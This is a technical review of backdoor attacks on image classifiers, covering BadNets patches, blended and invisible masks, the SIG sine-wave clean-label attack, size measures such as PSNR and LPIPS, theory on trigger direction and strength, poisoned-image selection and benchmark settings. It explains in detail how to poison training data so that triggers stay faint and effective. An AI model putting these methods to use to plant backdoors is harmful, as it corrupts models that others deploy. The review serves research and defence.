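# Steganographic and sinusoidal backdoor triggers in image classifiers: how small they are and why they are hard to defend against

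## Backdoor triggers, perturbation budgets and the first faint triggers (2017–2018)

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as digits, traffic signs or people's names. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier and that appears only when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored classifier is about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but it assigns pictures with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, called the target class.

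The earliest triggers were small and easy to see, such as a white square in a corner. From 2017 on, researchers also built triggers that spread a faint change over the whole picture: a cartoon at a few per cent opacity, a grid of slightly brighter pixels, a sine wave, a text in the lowest bits of the pixel values, or a message that a second neural network embeds in the image. Several of these borrow from steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. Two claims accompany these triggers: that they are tiny, and that they defeat defences because they are tiny. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) states that detection becomes substantially harder once a trigger is invisible. Both claims depend on how size is measured, and the usual measures give conflicting results.

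### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The basic method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, stamps the trigger on copies of a random share of the training images, gives the copies the target label and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. The version that later papers treat as standard uses a 3×3 white square in the lower right corner.

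This works because training adjusts the network's weights until its answers fit the labels. If the stamped pictures show dogs, ships and trucks but are all labeled "cat", they have nothing in common except the square. The easiest way to fit them is therefore a rule that links the square to "cat" and overrides everything else. Most of the training pictures are unstamped, so the network still learns the ordinary rules for pictures without the square.

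Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in the worst case 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. Some filters in the network's first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger. The team also poisoned a detector of American traffic signs and stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. The detector classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

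Three kinds of supplier are in a position to do this.

- A data supplier controls some images and their labels and nothing else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, had in mind an insider on a data-collection team who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set.
- A training service receives the customer's data and network design and returns finished weights. The customer checks accuracy on held-out images, but those carry no trigger, so the check passes. This attacker can also change the training settings or write weights by hand.
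- A model supplier publishes a trained network that others download and adapt. When Gu's team retrained the last layers of their backdoored American network on Swedish signs, the result was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The backdoor had survived, somewhat weakened.

The importance of a trigger's faintness depends on whether the victim buys data or a trained model. Someone who buys data can look through the poisoned images before training. A model's buyer never sees those images, so faintness matters only if a person or a program inspects the images the model is later given in use.

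### Two budgets

Writers on backdoors call an attack "stealthy" either because it changes each image very little or because it changes very few images. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of attacks and defences, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) say that the strength of a poisoning attack has two dimensions, the size of the change per poisoned image and the fraction of the training set that the attacker poisons. The limit on the change per image is called the perturbation budget, and the fraction poisoned is called the poisoning rate.

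A poisoning rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of the whole training set or of one class. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000, so an attacker who alters 500 images of one class has poisoned 1% of the set and 10% of the class. The difference can be much larger. In one face-recognition attack with a faint trigger, Chen and colleagues added 115 images to about 600,000, or 0.02%. The set covered 1,283 people, with roughly 470 pictures each on average, so 115 additions would make up about a fifth of the target class for an average person.

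### Measuring the change to one image

A colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is a level. Write δᵢ for the change the trigger makes to the i-th number. The common measures are then:

- ℓ0, the count of numbers that change at all (some papers count pixels instead);
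- ℓ2, the ordinary length of the change, √(Σδᵢ²);
- ℓ∞, the maximum change, the largest |δᵢ|;
- mean squared error, MSE = (1/d)·Σδᵢ², which is ℓ2 squared and divided by d;
- peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10·log10(255²/MSE), in decibels, where higher means a smaller change and where shrinking every δᵢ tenfold adds 20 dB.

Two other scores are meant to reflect how similar two images look to people. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) describes SSIM, the structural similarity index, as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure. SSIM is 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and a score of 0 means no difference.

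A trigger on a 32×32 colour image could be a 3×3 patch that changes each of its 27 colour values by 200 levels, a pattern that moves every value in the image up or down by 5, or a grid that raises the values of one pixel in four by 10.

| Measure | 3×3 patch, 200 levels | ±5 levels everywhere | +10 levels on one pixel in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (numbers changed) | 27 | 3,072 | 768 |
| ℓ2 (levels) | 1,039 | 277 | 277 |
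| ℓ∞ (levels) | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| MSE | 351.6 | 25 | 25 |
| PSNR (dB) | 22.7 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The patch has by far the smallest ℓ0 of the three, but it is the largest by every other measure in the table. The ±5 pattern and the grid have the same ℓ2 and PSNR, though the grid's maximum change is twice as big.

PSNR can also mislead because it averages the error over the whole picture, so the same patch counts as a smaller change in a larger picture. On a 224×224 image, the usual size for experiments on ImageNet photographs, the PSNR of the same 3×3 patch rises from 22.7 to 39.6 dB, while the ±5 pattern stays at 34.2. The patch now ranks as the fainter of the two triggers, although neither has changed.

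Measurements of real attacks show the same pattern. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports many scores for published attacks on CIFAR-10. Here are the scores for three of these attacks, with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures converted to levels. BadNets is the stamped patch, Blend is a faint picture laid over the whole image, and WaNet is a 2021 attack that warps the image slightly.

| Trigger | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
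|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 724 | 207 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 1,255 | 49 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 362 | 44 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |

The blended trigger, which its inventors designed to be hard to notice, has a quarter of the patch's maximum change but scores worse than the patch on every other measure. The visible patch's LPIPS score is close to WaNet's. In *I2I Backdoor* (2024), a study of models that turn one image into another, a patch also did well on LPIPS, with the best score of seven trigger types on most of the test sets. The paper suggests that LPIPS may be insensitive to small, meaningless local changes.

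Papers also use the same name for different triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a PSNR of 45.8 dB for its "Blended Attack", almost 25 dB better than Blend in the table above. Its version blends a 20×20 white square into one corner of a 224×224 image at 10% strength, while the version in the table covers the whole image. The square beat all the other attacks it was compared with on both PSNR and ℓ∞, but Li, Li and colleagues noted that it was still quite obvious to the eye, especially on a dark background.

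The best early evidence of how visible these triggers are to people is a small study in *WaNet* (2021). Participants learned how each attack works, then sorted 50 traffic-sign pictures, half of them with a trigger, into clean and poisoned. They got 28% wrong when the trigger was WaNet's warp, about four times the error rate for the best of the older triggers. They missed 38.6% of the warped pictures, where pure guessing would miss 50%. The study used only 25 source images, but forewarning the participants made it a severe test, and a less attentive data inspector would surely miss more. It also measures visibility directly, which PSNR does not. No PSNR threshold for visibility has been agreed. *IU* (2026) presents triggers between 26 and 34 dB as imperceptible, while the plain corner patch in the table above scores 25.8 dB.

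These scores also don't measure what happens inside the network. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found no positive correlation between how visually stealthy a trigger is and the paper's own measure of how well it blends into the model's internal processing.

### The first faint triggers

The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues mixes a fixed picture t into the image x:

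x′ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·t

The blend ratio λ lies between 0 and 1. Blending changes the image x by λ(t − x), so the change is largest where x differs most from the trigger picture t. This is why a white square shows up on a dark background. No pixel value can change by more than 255λ. Chen's team used two trigger pictures, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise, and let λ differ between the poisoned training images and the images they later used to set off the backdoor.

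The attack used a much fainter trigger in training than at test time. Blending Hello Kitty into the training images at λ = 0.02 changed no pixel value by more than about 5 levels, which means a PSNR of at least 34 dB and a very faint trigger. With 115 such images in the training set and a test trigger ten times stronger (λ = 0.2), the model classified 83.0% of triggered faces as the target person. With 577 images, the rate was 99.9%. But λ = 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 levels, and the paper describes a Hello Kitty at that strength as clearly visible, like a watermark. When the test trigger was reduced to λ = 0.1, the 115-image attack worked 37.3% of the time.

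At equal λ, people found the noise pattern much harder to see than the cartoon. With λ = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, 115 poisoned images gave 97.4% attack success, and accuracy on clean faces stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 97.83%. Another test used a network whose early layers were pretrained on clean faces and frozen. There the cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass 90% success, while the noise pattern reached 99.86% with 11. The two attacks also used different blend ratios, so the pattern alone may not explain the gap, but the number of poisoned images needed clearly depends on which pattern the attacker blends in and how strongly.

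In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) replaced the recognisable picture with two kinds of faint mask, each added directly to the image.

Their static mask is the grid from the worked example. It divides the image into small squares and raises the same pixel in each square by a fixed amount, 10 levels in the main experiments. To build the adaptive mask, the attacker starts with a trained classifier and images of one class. For each image, the attacker computes the smallest additional change that would move it to the boundary of the target class, adds that change to the mask, and clips the mask so that no value exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. The finished mask need not fool a clean model by itself. It only has to shift images in a direction that the network already partly associates with the target class, because training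 on the poisoned images strengthens that association.

The test set-up was narrower than Gu's or Chen's: each backdoor turned one class of German traffic sign into one other class, and the team averaged over five such pairs. With the limit at 10 levels, training from scratch and between 4,000 and 10,000 poisoned images (1.7–4.7% of the training set), they got these results:

- the adaptive mask succeeded 95–98% of the time when the attacker had access to the victim's training data and 88–92% without it;
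- the static mask reached 63–93% with access, and only 22–54% without.

So a model can learn a pattern unrelated to the classes at 10 levels, but only erratically. Li, Xue and colleagues later described the static mask as too hard for an already trained model to learn. But Liao reported that it succeeded 81–88% of the time when a trained model was updated with ten poisoned images to each batch of 128.

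On MNIST digits, which are simpler images, Liao and colleagues reduced the static mask's change to a single intensity level, the smallest an image file can store, and needed only ten poisoned images for nearly 100% success. If they used the same one-in-four grid as before, the trigger's PSNR is about 54 dB. They attributed the success of such a faint trigger to MNIST's clean backgrounds, and the theory below supports this explanation.

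They also tested two simple defences. Blurring the incoming images cut the success rate of an adaptive mask of 6 levels by 34.6% but barely affected the static mask of 10 levels. Adding random noise of up to ±20 levels to every pixel value, twice the size of the static mask, had little effect on either.

### Why a network can learn what the eye misses

A neural network can detect a trigger that is weaker than the noise in the image, because its basic operation is a weighted sum over many inputs, and small changes across many pixels can add up. The noise would hide the trigger if the network judged each pixel separately, roughly as a person does when looking for a blemish.

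A trigger can add either +Δ or −Δ to each of an image's d values. A detector can measure how far an image lies along the trigger's direction by multiplying each value by the trigger's sign at that position, adding up the products and dividing by √d to keep the scale fixed. Adding the trigger shifts this measurement by Δ√d. For Δ = 5 and d = 3,072 (a 32×32 colour image), the shift is 277 levels, although each value changes by only 5. On a 224×224 colour image, the same ±5 pattern produces a shift of about 1,940.

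Random noise gets no such boost, because its signs do not match the detector's and its contributions mostly cancel. Uniform noise of up to ±20 levels has a standard deviation of about 11.5 levels along any one direction, while Liao's static mask has a length of 277 levels along its own direction, so it is not surprising that the noise failed.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this arithmetic, before the backdoor literature existed, to explain why tiny changes can fool a clean model. The maximum change stays fixed while its effect on a weighted sum grows with the number of inputs, d, which the paper called "accidental steganography". The effect grows linearly in d if the typical weight is fixed, as in the paper, and as √d if the length of the weight vector is fixed, as here. A backdoor attacker can choose a direction and make the model sensitive to it through training,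 whereas an adversarial example has to use a direction to which the model is already sensitive.

Whether the network can find the trigger depends on the trigger's length relative to how much clean images vary in the same direction. If the average brightness of photographs has a standard deviation of 30 levels, then clean images have a standard deviation of 30·√3,072, or about 1,660 levels, along the direction that brightens every value equally. A trigger that adds 5 to every value moves an image by 277 levels, a sixth of that spread, so it is hard to tell apart from ordinary differences in brightness. A trigger that alternates between +5 and −5 like a chessboard is the same size by every pixel measure defined above, from ℓ0 to PSNR, but it is easier to detect. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so their values nearly cancel along this direction and clean images vary little.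 If the standard deviation there were 50 levels, for example, the trigger would move an image by more than five standard deviations.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) turned this intuition into theorems. It considers two classes and an attacker who adds a fixed vector η to a share ρ of the training inputs and relabels them all as the target class. An attack counts as successful if, as the training set grows, the errors on clean and triggered inputs both fall as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. Three of the results concern trigger size.

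For a given ℓ2 length, the best direction for η is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, that is the direction of least variance.

In the Gaussian case, η must also have a minimum length. With the best direction, an attack succeeds once ‖η‖² exceeds some constant times ln n, where n is the number of training examples, and fails below a smaller constant times ln n. This threshold grows slowly, so going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million raises the required length by a factor of only √2.

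If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length above zero in that direction succeeds.

The early experiments come close to this last case. Gu's team had checked that the corner pixel they used was dark in every clean MNIST digit. Many background pixels in MNIST are constant in the same way, which is why one level on a grid was enough for Liao. Photographs have camera noise and texture, so they vary at least slightly in every direction, and what matters is how much they vary in the directions where they vary least. Wang and colleagues argue that images lie close to a low-dimensional surface and that this explains why imperceptible triggers succeed. This is plausible, and they found that three stealthier attacks, including WaNet, change the low-variance dimensions of CIFAR-10 images more than the patch does. They also varied the brightness of a corner patch on CIFAR-10,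 and the classifier assigned triggered images to the target class 87% of the time at 15 levels and 99% at 30.

The theorems assume that the trigger is one constant vector. A blended picture only approximates this, and a trigger that varies from image to image doesn't meet the condition. The theorems also assume that the poisoning rate stays fixed as the data grow, and they leave open what happens when it shrinks towards zero. Finally, they assume a learner that handles the poisoned data as well as it would handle clean data. The results therefore describe what a good enough learner does in the long run. A particular network may do worse, as the erratic results of the static mask suggest.

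In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) take a different approach, studying linear models whose number of inputs is comparable to the number of training examples. They also find that the most damaging trigger direction is the one of least variance, and a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned showed the same pattern. Their result on trigger strength seems to conflict with that of Wang's team. Wang's bounds imply that a stronger trigger is always better for the attacker, whereas Flynn's team finds that success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then declines. The results differ because Wang's team uses the same trigger in training and testing, while Flynn's team fixes the test trigger and varies only the training one. When the training trigger is strong, the model fits the poisoned images with very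 little weight on it, so a fainter copy at test time has little effect.

Chen's 2017 table contains a hint of this. With 577 poisoned training images and the noise pattern tested at λ = 0.1, the attack worked 28.0% of the time after training at λ = 0.1 and 6.8% after training at λ = 0.2. The order reversed with a much stronger test trigger and fewer poisoned images, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

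An attacker who poisons fewer images needs a stronger trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exactly how much stronger for a single neuron with a linear and a squared term. If the model's internal features are fixed, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as the poisoned fraction to the power −1/2, so poisoning a hundredth as many images requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can adapt its features to the data, the exponent is −1/4 and the trigger has to be only about three times as strong. These exponents may not hold for modern classifiers, which are much more complex than one neuron. But in the paper's experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned their own features also needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoning rate.

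## A sine wave added to correctly labelled images: the SIG attack (2019)

The attacks of Gu, Chen and Liao all give the altered images a false label. Even if the trigger is faint, anyone who looks at a photograph of a truck labelled "cat" can see that the label is wrong, and a second classifier trained on other data could flag it automatically. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) avoided this in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so a cat with the trigger keeps its correct label. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and later papers call this one SIG, after the sinusoidal signal it adds.

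### Sufficient but not necessary

The attacker adds a fixed signal v to a fraction α of the target class's training images. At test time, the attacker adds the same signal to an image of any other class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network and no access to the other classes' training images.

Correct labels make the signal hard to plant, because a network learns mainly from images that it gets wrong. With the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to an image's label, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p. If a truck with the trigger is labelled "cat", p starts near 0, so the gradient is close to its maximum of 1, and the trigger is the only thing in the image that fits the label. For a correctly labelled cat, the network soon reaches p = 0.99 using the ears and fur. The gradient is then only 0.01, and the network can fit the label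 without learning the signal.

In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) stamped the ordinary corner patch on half the training images in one CIFAR-10 class without changing any labels. The trained model then assigned only 5.5% of patched test images to that class.

Barni's team aimed to make the signal a sufficient but not a necessary sign of the target class. The signal has to outweigh the content of an image from another class, but the model must still recognise ordinary images of the target class, which carry no signal. If α is too small, the network never learns the signal, but if it is too large, the network can identify the class by the signal alone and may neglect what the class looks like, which lowers benign accuracy.

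An earlier attack, *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, went to that extreme by changing one pixel in every training image of a class. Barni and colleagues point out that the pixel then becomes necessary as well as sufficient, so the network also has to misclassify images of that class when the pixel is missing.

### A ramp for digits, a sine for traffic signs

The attack comes with two main signals:

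- ramp: v(i, j) = j·Δ/m
- sine: v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2π·j·f/m)

Here i is the pixel's row, j its column and m the number of columns. Δ is the signal's strength in levels, and f is the number of full waves across the image. Neither formula depends on i, so the ramp brightens the image steadily from left to right and the sine produces vertical stripes. In colour images, all three channels receive the same signal.

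The ramp suits MNIST because the digits stand on an almost uniform dark background. A slow gradient on that background is hard for a person to notice but easy for a network to detect, since clean backgrounds contain nothing like it. Barni and colleagues report that the network had difficulty detecting the ramp in traffic sign photographs, which have more texture, so they used the sine with f = 6 for those images.

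This fits the theory that a trigger works best in a direction in which clean images vary little. Sunlight from one side brightens a photograph towards one edge, so a ramp looks like ordinary variation in lighting. Regular stripes about five pixels wide are much rarer in photographs of signs, but they are not the rarest pattern, and finer stripes worked far better.

### What the experiments found

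For the digits, the team trained a network that reaches 99% accuracy on clean data. They added a ramp of Δ = 30 to 20–40% of the images of one digit, then tested the network on images of all the other digits with ramps of the same strength or stronger. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for test ramps of Δ = 30 and Δ = 80.

| Target digit | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
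| 2 | 77 / 93 | 71 / 92 | 85 / 97 |
| 4 | 23 / 44 | 67 / 90 | 69 / 92 |
| 7 | 28 / 55 | 49 / 87 | 70 / 90 |
| 9 | 67 / 89 | 73 / 92 | 91 / 99 |

Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97% in every case. The target digit matters as much as the attacker's settings. At α = 0.2 and the same strength, the attack succeeds 77% of the time when the target is 2 and 23% when it is 4. Below α = 0.2, the attack weakens rapidly. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so small reversals, such as the dip for the digit 2 at α = 0.3, may be due to chance.

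The traffic signs came from GTSRB, the German benchmark that Liao's team also used, cut down to its 16 most common classes with about 1,000 training images each. The network was LeNet-5, a small design from the 1990s. With α = 0.2, f = 6 and Δ = 20 in training, Barni and colleagues measured these success rates, in per cent, at four test strengths:

| Target sign | Δ = 20 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 40 | Δ = 60 |
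|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (class 1) | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Speed limit (class 3) | 39 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| Prohibition (class 7) | 52 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| Danger (class 13) | 26 | 48 | 60 | 78 |

These figures overstate the attack's average success, because each one covers only the seven classes, out of fifteen, that were easiest to attack. If the attack had always failed on the other eight, the 73% in the top left corner would fall to 34% over all fifteen classes, and the 26% at the bottom would fall to 12%. The true averages lie between these lower figures and the reported ones.

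*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later ran the attack on all 43 GTSRB classes with the same Δ, f and α, without singling out easy classes. The attack succeeded 49% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 37% on a VGG19, another standard network.

When the target was the 50 km/h sign, the other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to attack, because they already resemble the target and the signal has less image content to outweigh. Altering more than a fifth of the target class's training images hardly helped on traffic signs. A stronger signal in the test images did help, but Barni and colleagues acknowledge that many cases need a rather large one. They wrote in their conference slides that the attack works on traffic signs, but less effectively than on MNIST.

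The team also planted two backdoors in one traffic-sign network, using stripes of f = 6 for one target class and f = 3 for another. At a test strength of 40 levels, the two signals succeeded 80% and 56% of the time, again averaged over the seven best classes. The network had therefore learned to distinguish the two stripe widths rather than react to any disturbance. A similar test on MNIST paired the ramp with a triangle signal, which rises to the middle of the image and falls again. Those backdoors also worked, though the network sometimes confused the two targets.

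### The size of the sine

On an image 32 pixels wide, a sine with Δ = 20 and f = 6 changes the first eight columns by about +18, +14, −8, −20, −8, +14, +18 and 0 levels. The next eight columns get the same values with the signs reversed, and then the pattern repeats. The mean square of a sine wave is half the square of its height, so MSE = Δ²/2. Doubling Δ therefore lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. For a 32×32 colour image, ignoring the clipping of very dark and very bright pixels:

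| Δ (= maximum change) | MSE | ℓ2 (levels) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 392 | 31.1 |
| 20 | 200 | 784 | 25.1 |
| 40 | 800 | 1,568 | 19.1 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 2,352 | 15.6 |

The sine triggers are not tiny by any measure that adds up the change across the whole image. The weakest sine that Barni's team used is slightly larger than the published corner patch measured earlier, which had an ℓ2 of 724 levels and a PSNR of 25.8 dB. This holds for both measures, although the sine's maximum change is only a tenth as large as the patch's. At Δ = 40, the sine is also larger than the blended picture, which had a PSNR of 21.0 dB.

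The paper's introduction calls the backdoor signal very weak and invisible, but its discussion of the traffic-sign example, with Δ = 20, describes the sine as almost but not perfectly invisible. For the digits, Barni and colleagues regard a ramp of Δ = 40 as safely hidden, although its PSNR is about 20.6 dB, well below the 25.1 dB of the sine they could still see. A smooth gradient on a dark background is harder to spot than stripes across a road sign, but the team judged both signals from example images and did not test them on observers.

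A trainer who checks the traffic-sign data sees stripes of Δ = 20, but someone who checks the finished model's inputs may see stripes of Δ = 60. That strength raised the attack's success rate to at least 78% on all four target signs, but it also makes the stripes easy to see, at 15.6 dB.

### What correct labels cost

As a share of the whole training set, the SIG attack alters a similar percentage of images to attacks that change labels. Barni and colleagues say their attack needs a percentage about ten times as large, but they compare their 20–40% of the target class with the 1–4% of the whole training set that they cite from Liao's team. With ten digits, 20–40% of one class is 2–4% of the set, and 200 of about 16,000 traffic signs is 1.25%.

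Clean-label attacks still need many more altered images than the most efficient label-changing attacks. SIG needs at least 1,200, compared with the ten that Liao's team needed on MNIST.

The share of the target class that is altered also affects how likely an inspector is to notice the attack. If a fifth of the class has stripes, someone who looks at ten random images from it has an 89% chance of seeing at least one striped image. An inspector can't find these images by looking for wrong labels, but has more chances to notice the stripes because more images are altered.

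Clean labels also limit how many images the attacker can alter, because all of them must belong to the target class. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, that is at most 1% of the training set.

### Choosing which images to alter

An attacker can poison fewer images by choosing them carefully. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) counted "forgetting events", the times during training when the network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. About 62% of the poisoned images were never forgotten. Removing up to 60% of the poisoned images, starting with those that had few forgetting events, barely changed the attack's success rate, but removing the often-forgotten ones weakened the attack badly.

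The 1 − p rule explains why. An image that is hard to classify keeps a low p for longer, so it keeps changing the network's weights, and part of that change strengthens the response to the signal. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with SIG on CIFAR-10. They ranked the target-class images by a standard measure of how wrong a network's predictions are, and the attack succeeded more often as they moved the signal to harder images.

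That ranking requires a model trained on all the classes, which an attacker who supplies only one class cannot build. Nguyen's team therefore used a public, pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features, then calculated each image's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The images farthest from the rest received the signal. With Δ = 20, f = 6 and a ResNet-18, SIG's success rates in per cent were:

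| Share of target class altered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | GTSRB, random | GTSRB, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.3 | 81.7 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| 10% | 60.5 | 85.4 | 48.1 | 56.1 |
| 20% | 78.5 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 56.6 |

On CIFAR-10, altering 250 selected images worked slightly better than altering 1,000 random ones. On traffic signs, selection helped by only four to eight percentage points. The number of altered images also had little effect on the random attack there, which agrees with Barni's finding that a larger α hardly helps.

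The same paper also tested SIG on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SIG succeeded 38.5% of the time with hard images, 13.8% with random ones and 2.9% with easy ones. On photographs of public figures, selecting which images to alter raised the success rate from 29% to 62%, but only when half of the target person's images were altered.

Selecting images this way also gives the trainer a clue, because the altered images are the unusual ones in their class. The trainer can compute the same distances with the same public network and inspect those images first.

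Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, refined the forgetting count for triggers other than the sine wave by also preferring images that get mistaken for a varied mix of wrong classes. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and labels unchanged, a blended-picture trigger succeeded 53% of the time on random images, 71% on images chosen by forgetting events and up to 85% with the added criterion. They also select images in which the trigger is hard to see, such as those with dark corners for a black patch, so selection can make the trigger less visible as well as reduce the number of images that need altering.

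In active learning, the victim's partly trained model picks the training images it is least certain about. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) attacked this set-up on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 1% of the images. SIG had higher success rates than a rival clean-label trigger for nearly every target class, though its success varied between classes.

### Choosing a better pattern

SIG needs to alter a large share of the target class partly because a sine wave makes a poor trigger. Huynh and colleagues replaced the fixed signal with a neural network that generates a trigger for each image. They alternated between training this generator and training a stand-in for the victim's classifier. With half the target class altered, the learned trigger reached 97.7% success with a maximum change of 10 levels, compared with 69.4% for SIG with 25 levels. With only 25 altered images, SIG fell to 0.3%, while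 the learned trigger, now allowed 16 levels, reached 72.3%.

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed pattern can do as well without any training. They looked for the pattern δ, with values between −1 and 1, that maximises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared length of the trigger in units of natural variation. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of clean images.

An attacker without data cannot estimate Σ, so the team assumed only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The expression then reduces to the sum of two terms. The first is the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, where g is the brightness pattern, and the second depends on the pattern's overall size. The total is largest when every pixel in the pattern has the opposite sign to its four neighbours, which makes a chessboard of single pixels. The neighbour term for SIG's sine is about a thirteenth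 of that for a chessboard with the same maximum change.

With 20 of the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class altered and changes limited to 10 levels, the chessboard trigger succeeded 95.7% of the time and the sine trigger 0.4%. With only one altered image, the chessboard still succeeded 74% of the time. Clean-label attacks therefore don't always need to alter a fifth of the class, as SIG does on these small images.

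On the larger photographs of a 100-class ImageNet subset, the chessboard again needed heavy poisoning, with 40% of the target class altered by 16 levels to reach 84% success. Moderate blurring of the test images also reduced the fine pattern's success on CIFAR-10 almost to zero.

Yang's team then compared patterns that all raise or lower every pixel value by 10 levels, so their ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and PSNR are identical except for differences caused by clipping.

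| Pattern, ±10 levels, 20 altered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random signs | 4.2% |
| Chessboard of 2×2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 84.0% |
| Chessboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

Success ranges from 4% to 96% at the same size, so the perturbation budget alone poorly predicts whether a trigger will work. The formula does not fully explain the ranking either. Random signs, 2×2 blocks and both kinds of stripes score about the same on the neighbour term, half as high as the single-pixel chessboard, yet their success rates differ by a factor of twenty. Regularity probably matters too, since a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and can detect a repeating pattern with very few of them.

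### The settings that benchmarks use

SIG is now standard in comparisons of attacks and defences, but the name covers triggers of very different sizes. BackdoorBench, a public collection of these methods, includes a version called *attack.SIG* that lets users adjust the strength, frequency and poisoning rate. Researchers who test defences choose their own values.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) used Δ = 20 on CIFAR-10 but raised it to 60 on GTSRB to make the attack succeed. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) also used 60 on a subset of ImageNet. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) needed 40 on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) used 40 on ordinary CIFAR-10. The PSNR values below follow from Δ.

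| Work | Images | Δ | PSNR (dB) | Share of target class altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | GTSRB, 16 classes | 20 | 25.1 | 20% |
| *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 25.1 | 80% |
| *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* | GTSRB | 60 | 15.6 | 80% |
| *The Victim and The Beneficiary* | ImageNet subset | 60 | 15.6 | 50% |
| *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* | CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 20 | 25.1 | 50% |
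| *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* | CIFAR-100, unequal classes | 40 | 19.1 | 80% |
| Huynh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 23.2 | 50% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 20 | 25.1 | 5–20% |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 19.1 | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.1 | 0.4% |

Some of these entries are uncertain. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* also lists a blend ratio of 0.5 for its ImageNet attack, and if that ratio scales the sine, the stripes reach 30 levels instead of 60. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives a mixing ratio of 0.2 for SIG but no Δ. It states that clean-label attacks, including SIG, needed a poisoning rate of 80%, while attacks with changed labels needed 10%.

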